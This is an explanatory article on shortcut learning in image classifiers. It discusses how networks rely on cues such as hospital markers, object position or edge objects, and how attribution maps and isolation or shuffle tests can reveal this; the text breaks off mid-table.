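# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: when a network decides from objects at the edge and ignores the object at the centre

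## Background: training accuracy, shortcuts and explanations

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network gets the right answers in a way its designers did not intend. In image classification, where a network gives each picture one label from a fixed list, this usually happens because several properties of the training pictures correlate with the label, and the network learns to depend on some of them and ignore others. Its accuracy on those pictures does not show which properties it depends on. Researchers have found the problem in photographs and medical scans, and have reproduced it in tiny artificial datasets where they placed every object themselves.

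### What training rewards

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers that record the brightness or colour of each pixel. Layers of arithmetic transform the grid, and a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, determines what each layer does. At the far end the network produces one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes and logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of class 1 is

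$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

so logits of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit, which means that a logit can move a long way before the answer changes.

Training starts from random weights or from weights already trained on another task. The program runs a labelled image through the network and computes a penalty, most often the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. If that probability was 88%, the penalty is about 0.13; if it was 12%, the penalty is about 2.1. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this process many times over the whole collection of training images.

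Nothing in this training loop depends on why the network gave an answer. An X-ray is labelled "pneumonia", for example, with no note of which part of the lung shows the disease. Once the penalty is close to zero, the weights change very little. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning as soon as it has found one simple predictor.

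Training accuracy is the share of the training images that the network labels correctly. High training accuracy proves little on its own, because a large network can memorise its training set. So practitioners hold back a random subset of their images before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. A high score on the held-back images rules out plain memorisation. But these images come from the same source as the training images (statisticians say "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.), so any feature that correlates with the label in one set also tends to correlate with it in the other. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, a network that detects grass instead of cows will still label the cows correctly in both sets.

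### The pneumonia classifier and the hospital's mark

A cue is any property of an image that helps to predict its label, such as an object's shape or position, the grass in the background, or a mark in a corner. Geirhos and colleagues give a now-standard medical example. A network detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals had much higher rates of pneumonia than others, the network could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital alone.

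In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, with X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the pooled test set, the trained network reached 0.931, but a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital could not help distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without.

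Their best evidence comes from varying how well the hospital predicted the disease. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia fixed. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from a third source in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap in the second case is too large to be noise.

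The metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left and right matters less than retellings of the study suggest. Zech and colleagues noticed it in heat maps of a network they had trained to identify the hospital, which was separate from their pneumonia network. The hospital network was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images, and it did not need the token. When the researchers divided the image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would not have removed the cue. The researchers could not determine what the pneumonia network itself had picked up.

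A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the cue, or not the only cue, that the designer meant the network to use. The definition has to refer to the designer's intention because whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird, but it would be the proper evidence if the task were to classify the habitat, and the bird would then be the shortcut. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as water birds on water, from those introduced by data collection. The hospital cue is largely the second kind, since it came from pooling two archives with very different patients and labelling rules.

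Reliance is the degree to which changing a cue changes the network's output. It is a property of the trained network and cannot be inferred from the statistics of the training set, such as a cue's predictive value. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data with two features whose predictive value they could set. They then tested each network on a grid of 900 inputs covering all combinations of the two features, and scored reliance by comparing how closely the network's decisions followed each one. When both features predicted the label equally well, the networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract from the input. If the difference in ease was large enough, they did so even when that feature was the worse predictor.

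### Many rules, one score

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called the general form of this difficulty the Rashomon effect, meaning that many different models have about the same minimum error. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories about them. In Breiman's example, an analyst looks for the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. Of the roughly 140,000 candidates, generally many fit within 1% of the best one, and each would lead the analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

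Breiman refers to different equations, but two different equations could in principle rely on the same evidence. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) restate the effect in terms of evidence, which is what matters for shortcuts. They write that many models can be equally accurate and "use different information for inference".

In a simple example, an image has two yes-or-no cues, a shape at the centre (A) and a mark in the corner (B). Each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and A and B have the same value in every training image. The rule "use either" outputs 1 if at least one cue is present.

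| A | B | In the training set? | "Use A" | "Use B" | "Use either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes, label 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes, label 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules score 100% on both the training images and the held-back images, because both sets come only from the first two rows. An image with A alone distinguishes "use B" from the other two rules, and an image with B alone distinguishes "use A", so telling all three apart requires both kinds of image. (A fourth rule, which answers 1 only when both cues are present, fits the training set equally well and answers 0 on both of the missing rows.) Collecting more images from the first two rows would not help. Images from the missing rows are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images of a kind that the training data did not contain, and most of the test designs in later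 sections are ways of making them.

Real networks are less clear-cut than the rules in the table. A logit can depend heavily on A and slightly on B, so reliance is a matter of degree. Equally accurate networks can also disagree on ordinary test images. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied only the random choices within training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Average accuracy was about 86%, and the runs typically differed by less than half a percentage point. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the networks within three points of the best disagreed. An image counts towards that figure even if only one network in a hundred differs from the rest.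 The rules in the table, by contrast, would never disagree on an ordinary test set.

### Heat maps, faithful and plausible

When accuracy does not reveal which cue a network uses, the most popular way to look for it is an attribution map, a heat map that scores each pixel or region for its part in the network's decision. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Class-activation methods (CAM) take the last layer that still keeps information about position, weight the outputs of its pattern detectors by their importance for the class, and add them up into a coarse map. Occlusion methods cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. Zech and colleagues used class-activation maps for their hospital heat maps and called such methods "inexact". Their maps had 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels,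 so each cell covered a block 32 pixels wide.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their paper is about language software, but the definitions also apply to image maps like this one. If a pneumonia network depends on the hospital's mark, a map that highlights the mark is faithful, even though it looks absurd. A map that highlights the lungs would seem medically sensible but misrepresent how the network decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

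Therefore, nobody can check whether maps are faithful by judging whether they make sense. Testing whether maps help people doesn't work either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. A system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the good-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

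Apicella and colleagues compared maps from pairs of their networks that gave the same answer to the same image, and found that the most highly scored pixels often differed. The networks may have used different evidence, but the difference may also be an artefact of the mapping method, and the researchers warn against treating it as proof of different mechanisms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the set of equally good models, and that another training run could produce a member that works quite differently.

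To judge an attribution map, one needs to know independently what the network uses. This is very hard with ordinary photographs, because nobody has a list of all the cues they contain. Zech and colleagues say the main limitation of their study was that they could not fully assess what else, besides the factors they had identified, tied an image to its hospital. Researchers therefore plant cues in synthetic images. They draw the objects, choose the positions and colours, and decide exactly which cues predict the label and how reliably. Several groups have also treated the planted objects as the set of pixels that a correct attribution map should mark.

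That step assumes that a network with a perfect score has learned to use what its designers planted. Zhang and colleagues object that training doesn't guarantee this, because a network that can tell squares from circles might use the whole square, its straight edges, or only a corner. In their two-object experiment, a network labelled every training image correctly but had learned nothing usable about the object at the centre.

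## Two images, two objects each: the network that ignored the centre

Zhang and colleagues trained their network on only two images, one for each class. The class 0 image has a rectangular object at the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The class 1 image has a round object at the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either object is enough to identify the class of its image, and the researchers counted both as features a correct network should use.

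After training, the network labelled both images correctly, so its training accuracy was 100%. The researchers then split each image into two, one with only the edge object and one with only the central object. A test set that shows each object alone is an isolation test. The network labelled both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, a result the researchers describe as a random guess.

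| What the image shows | Class 0 | Class 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects (training) | rectangle at the centre, smaller one at top left | round object at the centre, another at lower right | 100% |
| Edge object alone | rectangle at top left | round object at lower right | 100% |
| Central object alone | rectangle at the centre | round object at the centre | 50% |

They concluded that the network had completely ignored the object at the centre.

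The researchers designed the experiment to challenge benchmarks that treat planted objects as the answer key, the set of pixels that a correct attribution map should mark. If the two-object network did ignore the centre, a faithful map would mark only the edge object, and a benchmark with both objects in its answer key would penalise that map for leaving out the centre object.

Some newer benchmarks still rely on the assumption that a trained network uses whatever features the designers planted. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a benchmark of six geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds do not predict the class, so the paper argues that it is reasonable to assume the trained network decides from the shapes. This addresses shortcuts in the background, but it would not have helped in the two-object experiment, where the network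 ignored a planted object that predicted the label perfectly. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the assumption by pairing each dataset with a model whose internal mechanism is known in advance.

The AttributionLab paper is inconsistent about whether the edge object is a shortcut. Its appendix treats both objects as the ground truth of the task, but its main text gives the edge objects as an example of a spurious correlation. The edge object still counts as a shortcut here because it was not the only cue the designers intended. The argument depends on whether a network with a perfect score used everything it was supposed to use, not on this label.

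### What 50% means with two images

A trained network normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so "random guess" is a misleading description. With one test image per class, a score of 50% means the network gave both central objects the same label.

A network that ignores the centre must produce this result. Once the edge objects are removed, the two images differ only at the centre, so the network gives both the same logits and therefore the same label, which is right for one of them.

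The reverse does not follow. A network can respond differently to the two central objects and still give them the same label, as long as both responses fall on the same side of the decision boundary. Here is an illustration with assumed numbers. Let $C$ stand for the central object and $E$ for the edge object. Each is −1 if the object comes from class 0, +1 if it comes from class 1, and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the network computes

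$$\text{output} = 0.5\,C + 3E + 0.8$$

where the output is the class 1 logit minus the class 0 logit, so that a positive number means class 1. The full images give −2.7 and 4.3, and both are correct. The edge objects alone give −2.2 and 3.8, also correct. The central objects alone give 0.3 and 1.3, so the network labels both as class 1 and scores 50%.

This network reproduces the reported results exactly, yet it does use the centre. Replacing the central rectangle with the round object raises the output by 1.0, which is a change in the right direction. The probability it assigns to class 1 rises from 57% to 79%.

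The accuracy score hides this because of the 0.8, which is the output for a blank image. No training image is blank, so nothing in training pushes that number towards zero. Write the formula more generally as $cC + eE + b$, with $c$ zero or positive. The pattern of 100%, 100% and 50% then appears whenever

$$c < |b| < e$$

So the isolation test compares the weight of the centre with the offset $b$, but the question was whether that weight is zero. If the offset were exactly zero, a centre weight of 0.001 would be enough for a score of 100% on the central objects, so neither score measures how much the network relies on the centre.

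One could reply that a centre this weak doesn't matter, since it never changes the answer. The full set of combinations helps to judge that reply. The centre can hold a rectangle, a round object or nothing, and the edge can hold the top left rectangle, the lower right round object or nothing, which makes nine images. In the illustration their outputs are:

| Edge object | Central rectangle | Central round object | Nothing at the centre |
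|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle at top left | −2.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Round object at lower right | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| None | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The values in each row all have the same sign, so the centre doesn't change the label in any of the nine images. Looking only at the labels, we could fairly say that this network ignores the centre.

The reply is weaker for attribution maps, because many mapping methods explain a logit or a probability and not just the final label. The outputs for the two full images differ by 7.0, and the central objects account for 1.0 of that, or about 14%, so a map that gave the centre a small share of the credit would be right. Zhang and colleagues give a stricter standard elsewhere in their appendix, where they define a dummy feature as one whose change never affects the output, whatever the other features are. If the centre were a dummy feature, the three numbers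 in each row of the table would be equal. The isolation test gave only the signs of two numbers in the bottom row.

Even the labels leave a lot open. The experiment used six of the nine images: two for training and four for testing. The missing ones are the blank image and the two mismatched images, which combine the centre of one class with the edge of the other. Training fixes two of the nine labels, which leaves $2^7 = 128$ ways to label the rest. The result for the edge objects reduces these to 32, and the result for the central objects reduces them to 16. In only two of those 16 is the label independent of the centre throughout. (The 16 are not equally likely, and a network blind to the centre is a simpler explanation than most of the alternatives.)

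### One edge object may be enough

The network may have used even less of the images than the researchers thought. The rule "an object at the top left means class 0, and anything else means class 1" labels both training images correctly. It also labels both edge objects correctly, because the round object at the lower right counts as "anything else". It puts both central objects in class 1, so it scores 50% on them. The opposite rule, based only on whether there is an object at the lower right, fits just as well.

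A network with the top left rule would use one of the four planted objects. It would recognise the class 1 image by the absence of an object at the top left, so a faithful map of that image might highlight an empty patch of background there. A person looking at that map would think the mapping method had failed.

This possibility strengthens the researchers' case against treating the planted objects as an answer key, but it weakens the more specific claim that the network learned to use more than one of the objects at the edge.

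It is also unclear whether the network used the shape of the edge objects or their position. At both the edge and the centre, the class 0 object is rectangular and the class 1 object is round, so a network that had learned to tell straight sides from curves at the edge might be expected to do the same at the centre. This network did not, which is a reason to suspect that it used position, since only the edge objects differ in position between the classes.

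How strong this reason is depends on the type of network. The paper gives no architecture for this experiment, but its limitations section restricts the whole study to convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons, so the network was presumably one of these. In a multilayer perceptron, each pixel has its own weights in the first layer, so what the network learns about a rectangle at the top left does not carry over to one at the centre, even if it has learned the shape in detail. Failure at the centre would therefore not be surprising. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so a detector that responds to a corner at the top left will also respond to the same kind of corner at the centre. If the network was convolutional, its failure suggests that the later layers depended on where the detectors responded, or on the size of the object.

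The researchers could distinguish several of these possibilities using the images they already had, if they reported logits as well as accuracy. The next table compares three invented networks. The first ignores the centre and uses both edge objects ($3E + 0.8$). The second is the network from the earlier illustration, which relies slightly on the centre. The third follows the top left rule, and outputs −3 if there is an object at the top left and +3 otherwise. Each network scores 100%, 100% and 50%.

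| Change to the image | Blind to the centre | Small reliance on the centre | Top left rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the central rectangle, shown alone, with the round object | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Remove the lower right object from the class 1 image | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Remove the top left object from the class 0 image | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Each entry measures how far the output moves. Removing the edge object from a full image produces one of the isolation images, so every entry compares two of the original six images. A real network's numbers would be less tidy, but differences this large would still be easy to see.

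Other questions require new images. A network might use the centre only when there is also an object at the edge, in which case comparing the central objects alone could show no difference. To check, one would put the round object at the centre of the class 0 image and the rectangle at the centre of the class 1 image, and see whether the outputs change. To separate shape from position, one would swap the two edge objects, so that the rectangle is at the lower right and the round object is at the top left. If the label follows the position, the network uses position, the cue that the stars and moons in the next section isolate. An image with both edge objects would distinguish the two one-object rules, because a network that uses only the top left would output class 0 and one that uses only the lower right would output class 1.

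### Do the images force the result?

The two training images do not strictly force a network to rely on the objects at the edge, since a network that used only the central objects would also label both images correctly. But the images may make the edge objects so natural to use that almost any trained classifier would rely on them. In that case, we would learn more from the experiment about the drawings than about networks.

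The description of the experiment gives no pixel sizes, so the numbers here are assumed for illustration. Each pixel is 1 if it belongs to an object and 0 if it is background. The central object of class 0 is a square of 8 by 8 pixels (64 pixels). The central object of class 1 is a disc that covers 52 pixels of the same square, leaving out three at each corner. At the edge, class 0 has a 4 by 4 square (16 pixels) at the top left, and class 1 has a disc of 12 pixels at the lower right.

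The edge objects are a more important cue than the central objects, although they are smaller. They make up only 28 of the 144 object pixels but supply 28 of the 40 pixels that distinguish the two images. They are in different places in each image, so all of their pixels differ, whereas the central objects differ only in their 12 corner pixels.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Many linear classifiers separate the two images, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one that leaves the widest gap between them. With only two images, its weights are image 1 minus image 0, and its threshold is midway between the two images' weighted sums.

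That gives a weight of +1 to the 12 pixels of the edge disc, and −1 to the 16 pixels of the edge square and to the 12 corner pixels that only the central square fills. All other pixels get 0. The weighted sum is −28 for the class 0 image and 12 for the class 1 image, so the midpoint is −8. Subtracting it gives these scores, where a positive score means class 1:

| What the image shows | Class 0 | Class 1 |
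|---|---|---|
| Both objects | −20 | 20 |
| Edge object alone | −8 | 20 |
| Central object alone | −4 | 8 |

The maximum-margin classifier passes both isolation tests. The edge contains more than twice as many useful pixels as the centre, but this classifier still labels the central objects correctly.

A linear classifier that ignores the centre would also fit the training images. If it used the same weights at the edge and 0 everywhere else, it would score the full images −14 and 14 and both central objects 2, which reproduces the reported 50%. But if changing one pixel counts as a distance of 1, each training image would lie 2.65 from its boundary, compared with 3.16 for the maximum-margin classifier. A preference for wide margins therefore favours using the centre.

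With these sizes, the reported outcome depended on the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, and a different network could have produced a different outcome on the same images.

This conclusion holds for a fair range of other sizes. Suppose the central square has $a$ pixels that the central disc does not fill, the edge square has $s$ pixels and the edge disc has $d$. The maximum-margin classifier passes both isolation tests when

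$$|s - d| < a < s + d$$

In the example, that means the central shapes differ in between 5 and 27 pixels. If they differed in only three, the classifier would give them scores of 0.5 and 3.5 and score 50% on the centre test, failing it, even though those three pixels would have weights as large as those of any pixel at the edge. The previous illustration showed the same problem, but here no one designed the classifier to produce it.

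A trained network may neglect a cue that a maximum-margin classifier would use, partly because training on these images doesn't distinguish between the cues. In the formula $cC + eE + b$, the values for the central and edge objects are always either both −1 or both +1 in the training set. Each training step on the cross-entropy loss therefore changes $c$ and $e$ by the same amount. If they start at 0 and 2.5, they can grow to 0.5 and 3, but the difference of 2.5, which comes entirely from the starting weights, remains throughout training.

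Adding a layer makes one cue's lead over the other last longer. Suppose each cue's effect is the product of two weights, one in each layer, and that these weights start out equal. The training step on each weight is then proportional to the other weight, so the cue that starts ahead also grows faster. If the steps are small, the ratio between the two cues' effects stays the same, so effects of 0.01 and 0.06, a difference too small to notice, would grow to 0.5 and 3. Random starting weights could create such a lead, and so could the pixel counts, since 28 differing pixels can produce a stronger signal than 12.

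This account is consistent with the preference for easily extracted features that Hermann and colleagues found, but it only sketches one possible cause in a much simpler network. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why their network neglected the centre. Their more general explanation is that networks tend to have more adjustable weights than their task needs, which makes it harder for them to learn the true labelling rule.

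### One network and two images

The AttributionLab paper reports neither the architecture nor the number of training runs for this experiment. Zhang and colleagues first presented the paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on explainable AI, and the February 2024 revision does not add these details. Joint first author Li's list of selected publications, which runs to 2026, includes only the workshop version and has no link to code. Other researchers therefore can't easily repeat the exact experiment, though they could draw two similar images and train their own network.

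The number of runs matters because the result rests on so few test images. A network that responded arbitrarily to every unfamiliar image, as if tossing a coin, would have a one in four chance of labelling both edge objects correctly and a one in two chance of labelling exactly one of the central objects correctly. It would therefore produce the reported pattern in one run out of eight. Ten runs that all gave this pattern would be much harder to attribute to chance, since coin tosses would produce that about once in a billion attempts.

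A single run is defensible because one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that a network with perfect accuracy has learned to use everything its designers planted. The experiment doesn't need to show that most networks neglect the centre, but it does need this network to be a real counterexample. We cannot tell from the published accuracy scores whether the network relied on the centre a little or not at all. Slight reliance would be almost as damaging as none to an answer key that treats all the planted pixels as equally important, but it would make the literal claim that the network completely ignored the centre false.

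We cannot tell from one network how often this happens. Breiman's small networks varied a lot with their starting weights, so another run on the two images might well have produced a network that used the centre, or one that used both objects about equally.

The isolation images are also unlike anything in the training data, where every image had two objects. Zhang and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that a network's output can change because an altered image is unfamiliar, even if the altered pixels were unimportant. This concern applies to their own test, though much more to one half than the other.

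The edge result is fairly reliable. The network classified both edge objects correctly even though most of the object pixels had been removed from each image, and a general disturbance from unfamiliar input would not normally produce two different, correct answers. The result also excludes some rules that fit the training images. For instance, with the pixel sizes assumed earlier, the full class 0 image has 80 object pixels and the full class 1 image has 64, so a network could separate them by total brightness. That network would fail the edge test because it would give the same label to both edge objects, which have only 16 and 12 pixels.

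The centre result is more open to another explanation. A network might use the central object when an edge object is present but give the same answer whenever the edge is empty. It would then score 50% on the central objects for a reason that has little to do with how it handles the training images. The two mismatched images, with the centre of one class and the edge of the other, would be a better check because they keep an object in both places. The network has not seen these combinations, but it has seen each object in the same position.

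Having only one image per class also limits the result. Nothing varies within a class, so a rule about a few fixed pixels works as well as a rule about shapes. In a larger synthetic dataset where the objects varied in position and size, a rule about fixed pixels would make mistakes, and training would push the network away from it. The network could still ignore one of two planted cues, as long as the other predicted every label.

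## Stars and moons: position instead of shape

Geirhos and colleagues ran an experiment with a training set of 4,000 images, each 200 by 200 pixels with a single white shape. Half of the images show a star, which can appear anywhere in the top right or bottom left quarter. The other half show a moon, which can appear anywhere in the top left or bottom right quarter. Position therefore predicts the label as well as shape does. So does size, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

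The researchers trained two networks on these images. One was a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) with three layers of 1,024 units. The other was a convolutional network with three layers of 128 filters (small pattern detectors), followed by global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image. The test set had 1,000 new stars and 1,000 new moons, and this time either shape could appear anywhere. This is a shuffle test, in which one cue, here position, is reassigned at random so that it no longer predicts the label.

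| Network | Training images | Test images with random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional, with global average pooling | 100% | 100% |

The fully connected network probably classified the test images by the shape's position, although the paper describes its result as random guessing. In about half of the test images, the shape lies in one of its usual quarters, and the network easily classified new images of that kind. If it got all of those right, its overall score of 51.0% means that it got about 98% of the others wrong, as a network that went by position would. A network that guessed randomly would get about half of each group right, so scoring the two groups separately would show whether this one was guessing.

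### Why the architecture made the difference

The fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, about 41 million in the first layer, which make position very easy to detect. For example, a single unit could have a weight of +1 for every pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters and −1 for every other pixel. The sum of its weights over the white pixels would be positive for every star in the training set and negative for every moon, so the unit could solve the task without any information about shape.

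Shape is much harder to learn, since the network would have to learn it separately for each place, and no training image had a star at the top left. White pixels appeared there only in images of moons, so training could associate them only with moons, and a star there in the test counts as evidence for "moon".

Each convolutional filter covered 5 by 5 pixels, so a first-layer filter needed only 25 weights for a greyscale image. Because a filter is the same everywhere, moving a star across the canvas moves the filter's responses with it but otherwise leaves them almost unchanged. The responses can change slightly because this network applied its filters only at every second position. Averaging the responses then discards most of the information about where they occurred.

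This example uses a row of nine pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black. The filter covers two neighbouring pixels and outputs 1 if both are white and 0 otherwise.

| Row of pixels | Filter responses | Average response | First four pixels minus last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0.125 | −2 |
| 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 2 |

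The first two rows show the same shape in different positions, and the third shows a different shape with the same number of white pixels. A classifier that receives only the average response can distinguish the shapes but not their positions. A fully connected unit could compute the sum in the last column, which differs between positions but not between shapes.

The convolutional network's perfect score still doesn't prove that it used shape. The average response of a filter that responds to any white pixel equals the share of white pixels in the image, which is larger for stars. Geirhos and colleagues list counting white pixels among the rules that fit their training data, and note that a test set with random sizes would rule it out, but their test randomised only the positions.

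### How image borders reveal position

In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues claim that a convolutional network would be unable to take the position shortcut "by design". This is too strong as a general claim, because a filter near the border extends past the image. The usual solution is zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros.

Suppose a filter three pixels wide passes over the same row of nine pixels, copying its right-hand pixel and ignoring the other two. As the centre of the filter moves from pixel 1 to pixel 9, the filter copies pixels 2 to 9 and then a zero from the padding. It never copies pixel 1. The filter therefore responds once to a single white pixel at the far right but never to one at the far left, and this difference remains after pooling.

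Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can learn to classify by position. They placed the same patch at either the top left or the bottom right of an image. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling (which keeps the largest response instead of the average) learned to classify the location perfectly. Larger networks have more ways to use position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) argues that position information survives pooling because pooling keeps the filters separate. For example, if one filter responds only near the top of the image, its average alone indicates whether something is there.

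The effect can reach far from the border, because each layer combines responses from a wider area than the one before. Kayhan and van Gemert added black borders of increasing width around their images to test how far from the border networks could still classify location. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, could still do so at 128 pixels. In a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the nearest border. BagNet-33, which limits each final response to an area of 33 by 33 pixels, failed far from the border.

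Each final response in the stars and moons network depends on an even smaller area, 29 by 29 pixels, because the network has three layers of 5 by 5 filters applied at every second position. About three-quarters of these areas lie entirely inside the canvas. So the footnote is roughly right about the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained, but wrong about many deeper ones.

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested whether a network would use position when it had another cue. Each image contained a red block and a green block on a black background. The class depended on which was further left, but the researchers also put one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. They trained each type of network ten times and reported these average accuracies:

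| Treatment of the border | Same positions as in training | Positions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Padding that wraps around from the opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so that every filter weight reaches every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The networks in the first two rows relied almost entirely on position. Those in the last two could not use it, so they had to learn the order of the colours, which they did imperfectly. A developer who saw only the ordinary test scores would have chosen a network from the first row, which is the worst choice if the blocks can move.

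Removing the padding made the problem worse, so the zeros themselves are not the cause. The problem depends on whether the filters treat pixels near the border differently from the rest. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found that wider zero padding gave a network more information about position. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, but the tasks were different. Their network had to output position itself, whereas Kayhan and van Gemert's pooled all the responses into one decision about the class.

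### Three architectures with the same planted shortcut

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes information between the patches. The mixing step doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so designers normally add a positional encoding, which is numbers representing where each patch came from. A transformer can then use position almost as directly as a fully connected network can.

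*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) tested how much a trained transformer depends on position by changing 20 internal features that carry it and leaving the pixels alone. Replacing each patch's values for these features with those from the same position in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping the values between different patches of the same image lowered it by 25 to 32 points, and in one case the network's answer changed from a coffee pot to a water jug. This drop doesn't show that the network uses position as a shortcut, because a transformer also needs to know where the patches are to recognise a shape that spans several of them.

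In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared how much convolutional networks, multilayer perceptrons and vision transformers rely on a planted position cue. They trained the networks on four benchmark datasets, adding a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to each training image, in a different place for each class. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the difference between accuracy on test images with the square and accuracy on test images without it.

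Accuracy was nearly perfect with the square present and fell considerably without it. The drop was largest for transformers with positional encodings, smaller for perceptrons, and smallest for convolutional networks. The researchers plot these differences without printing the values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. They also added a second type of shortcut, a change in the brightness of one region that correlated with the class, but their ranking covers only the position cue.

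Their account of transformers without positional encodings is contradictory. The abstract singles these out as almost entirely ignoring the real content of the images, and Suhail and colleagues (2025) used the same sentence in an earlier workshop version. The results section of the 2026 paper reports instead that they performed much closer to convolutional networks. The results section is more believable, since a transformer without positional encodings has less information about where the square is. (It may still have some, for instance if the square falls in a different part of a patch for each class.)

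The networks also relied more on the shortcut when the researchers used a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, so the architecture alone does not determine the result. It is also unclear whether global pooling explains the convolutional networks' advantage, because the 2026 paper doesn't specify whether they used it. Many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers, which can use position directly.

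Another weakness of the test is that it removes the square instead of moving it. Every training image had a square, so the network could have lost some accuracy because images without one were unfamiliar. A better test would move the square in an image of one class to the position it has in another class. If the network then chose the class that matched the square's position, this would show directly that the position had outweighed the rest of the image.

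### A control for the edge objects

The stars and moons example shows that a fully connected network could easily have learned the top left rule in the two-object experiment without detecting any shape. A convolutional network could learn it too, because the objects are at the edge of the image, where even shallow networks can detect position.

The natural control is to train a new network with both edge objects in the same place, say the top left. Position then no longer predicts the class, so the network has to use some other difference between the edge objects, or use the object at the centre. This control doesn't show what the original network used, but one could investigate that by swapping the edge objects in its input images without retraining it.

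The pixel sizes assumed earlier show how much this might change. If the edge disc fills the edge square except for its corners, putting both at the top left reduces the number of pixels in which they differ from 28 to 4. The central objects still differ in 12. The maximum-margin classifier then gives these scores, where a positive score means class 1:

| What the image shows | Class 0 | Class 1 | Accuracy |
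|---|---|---|---|
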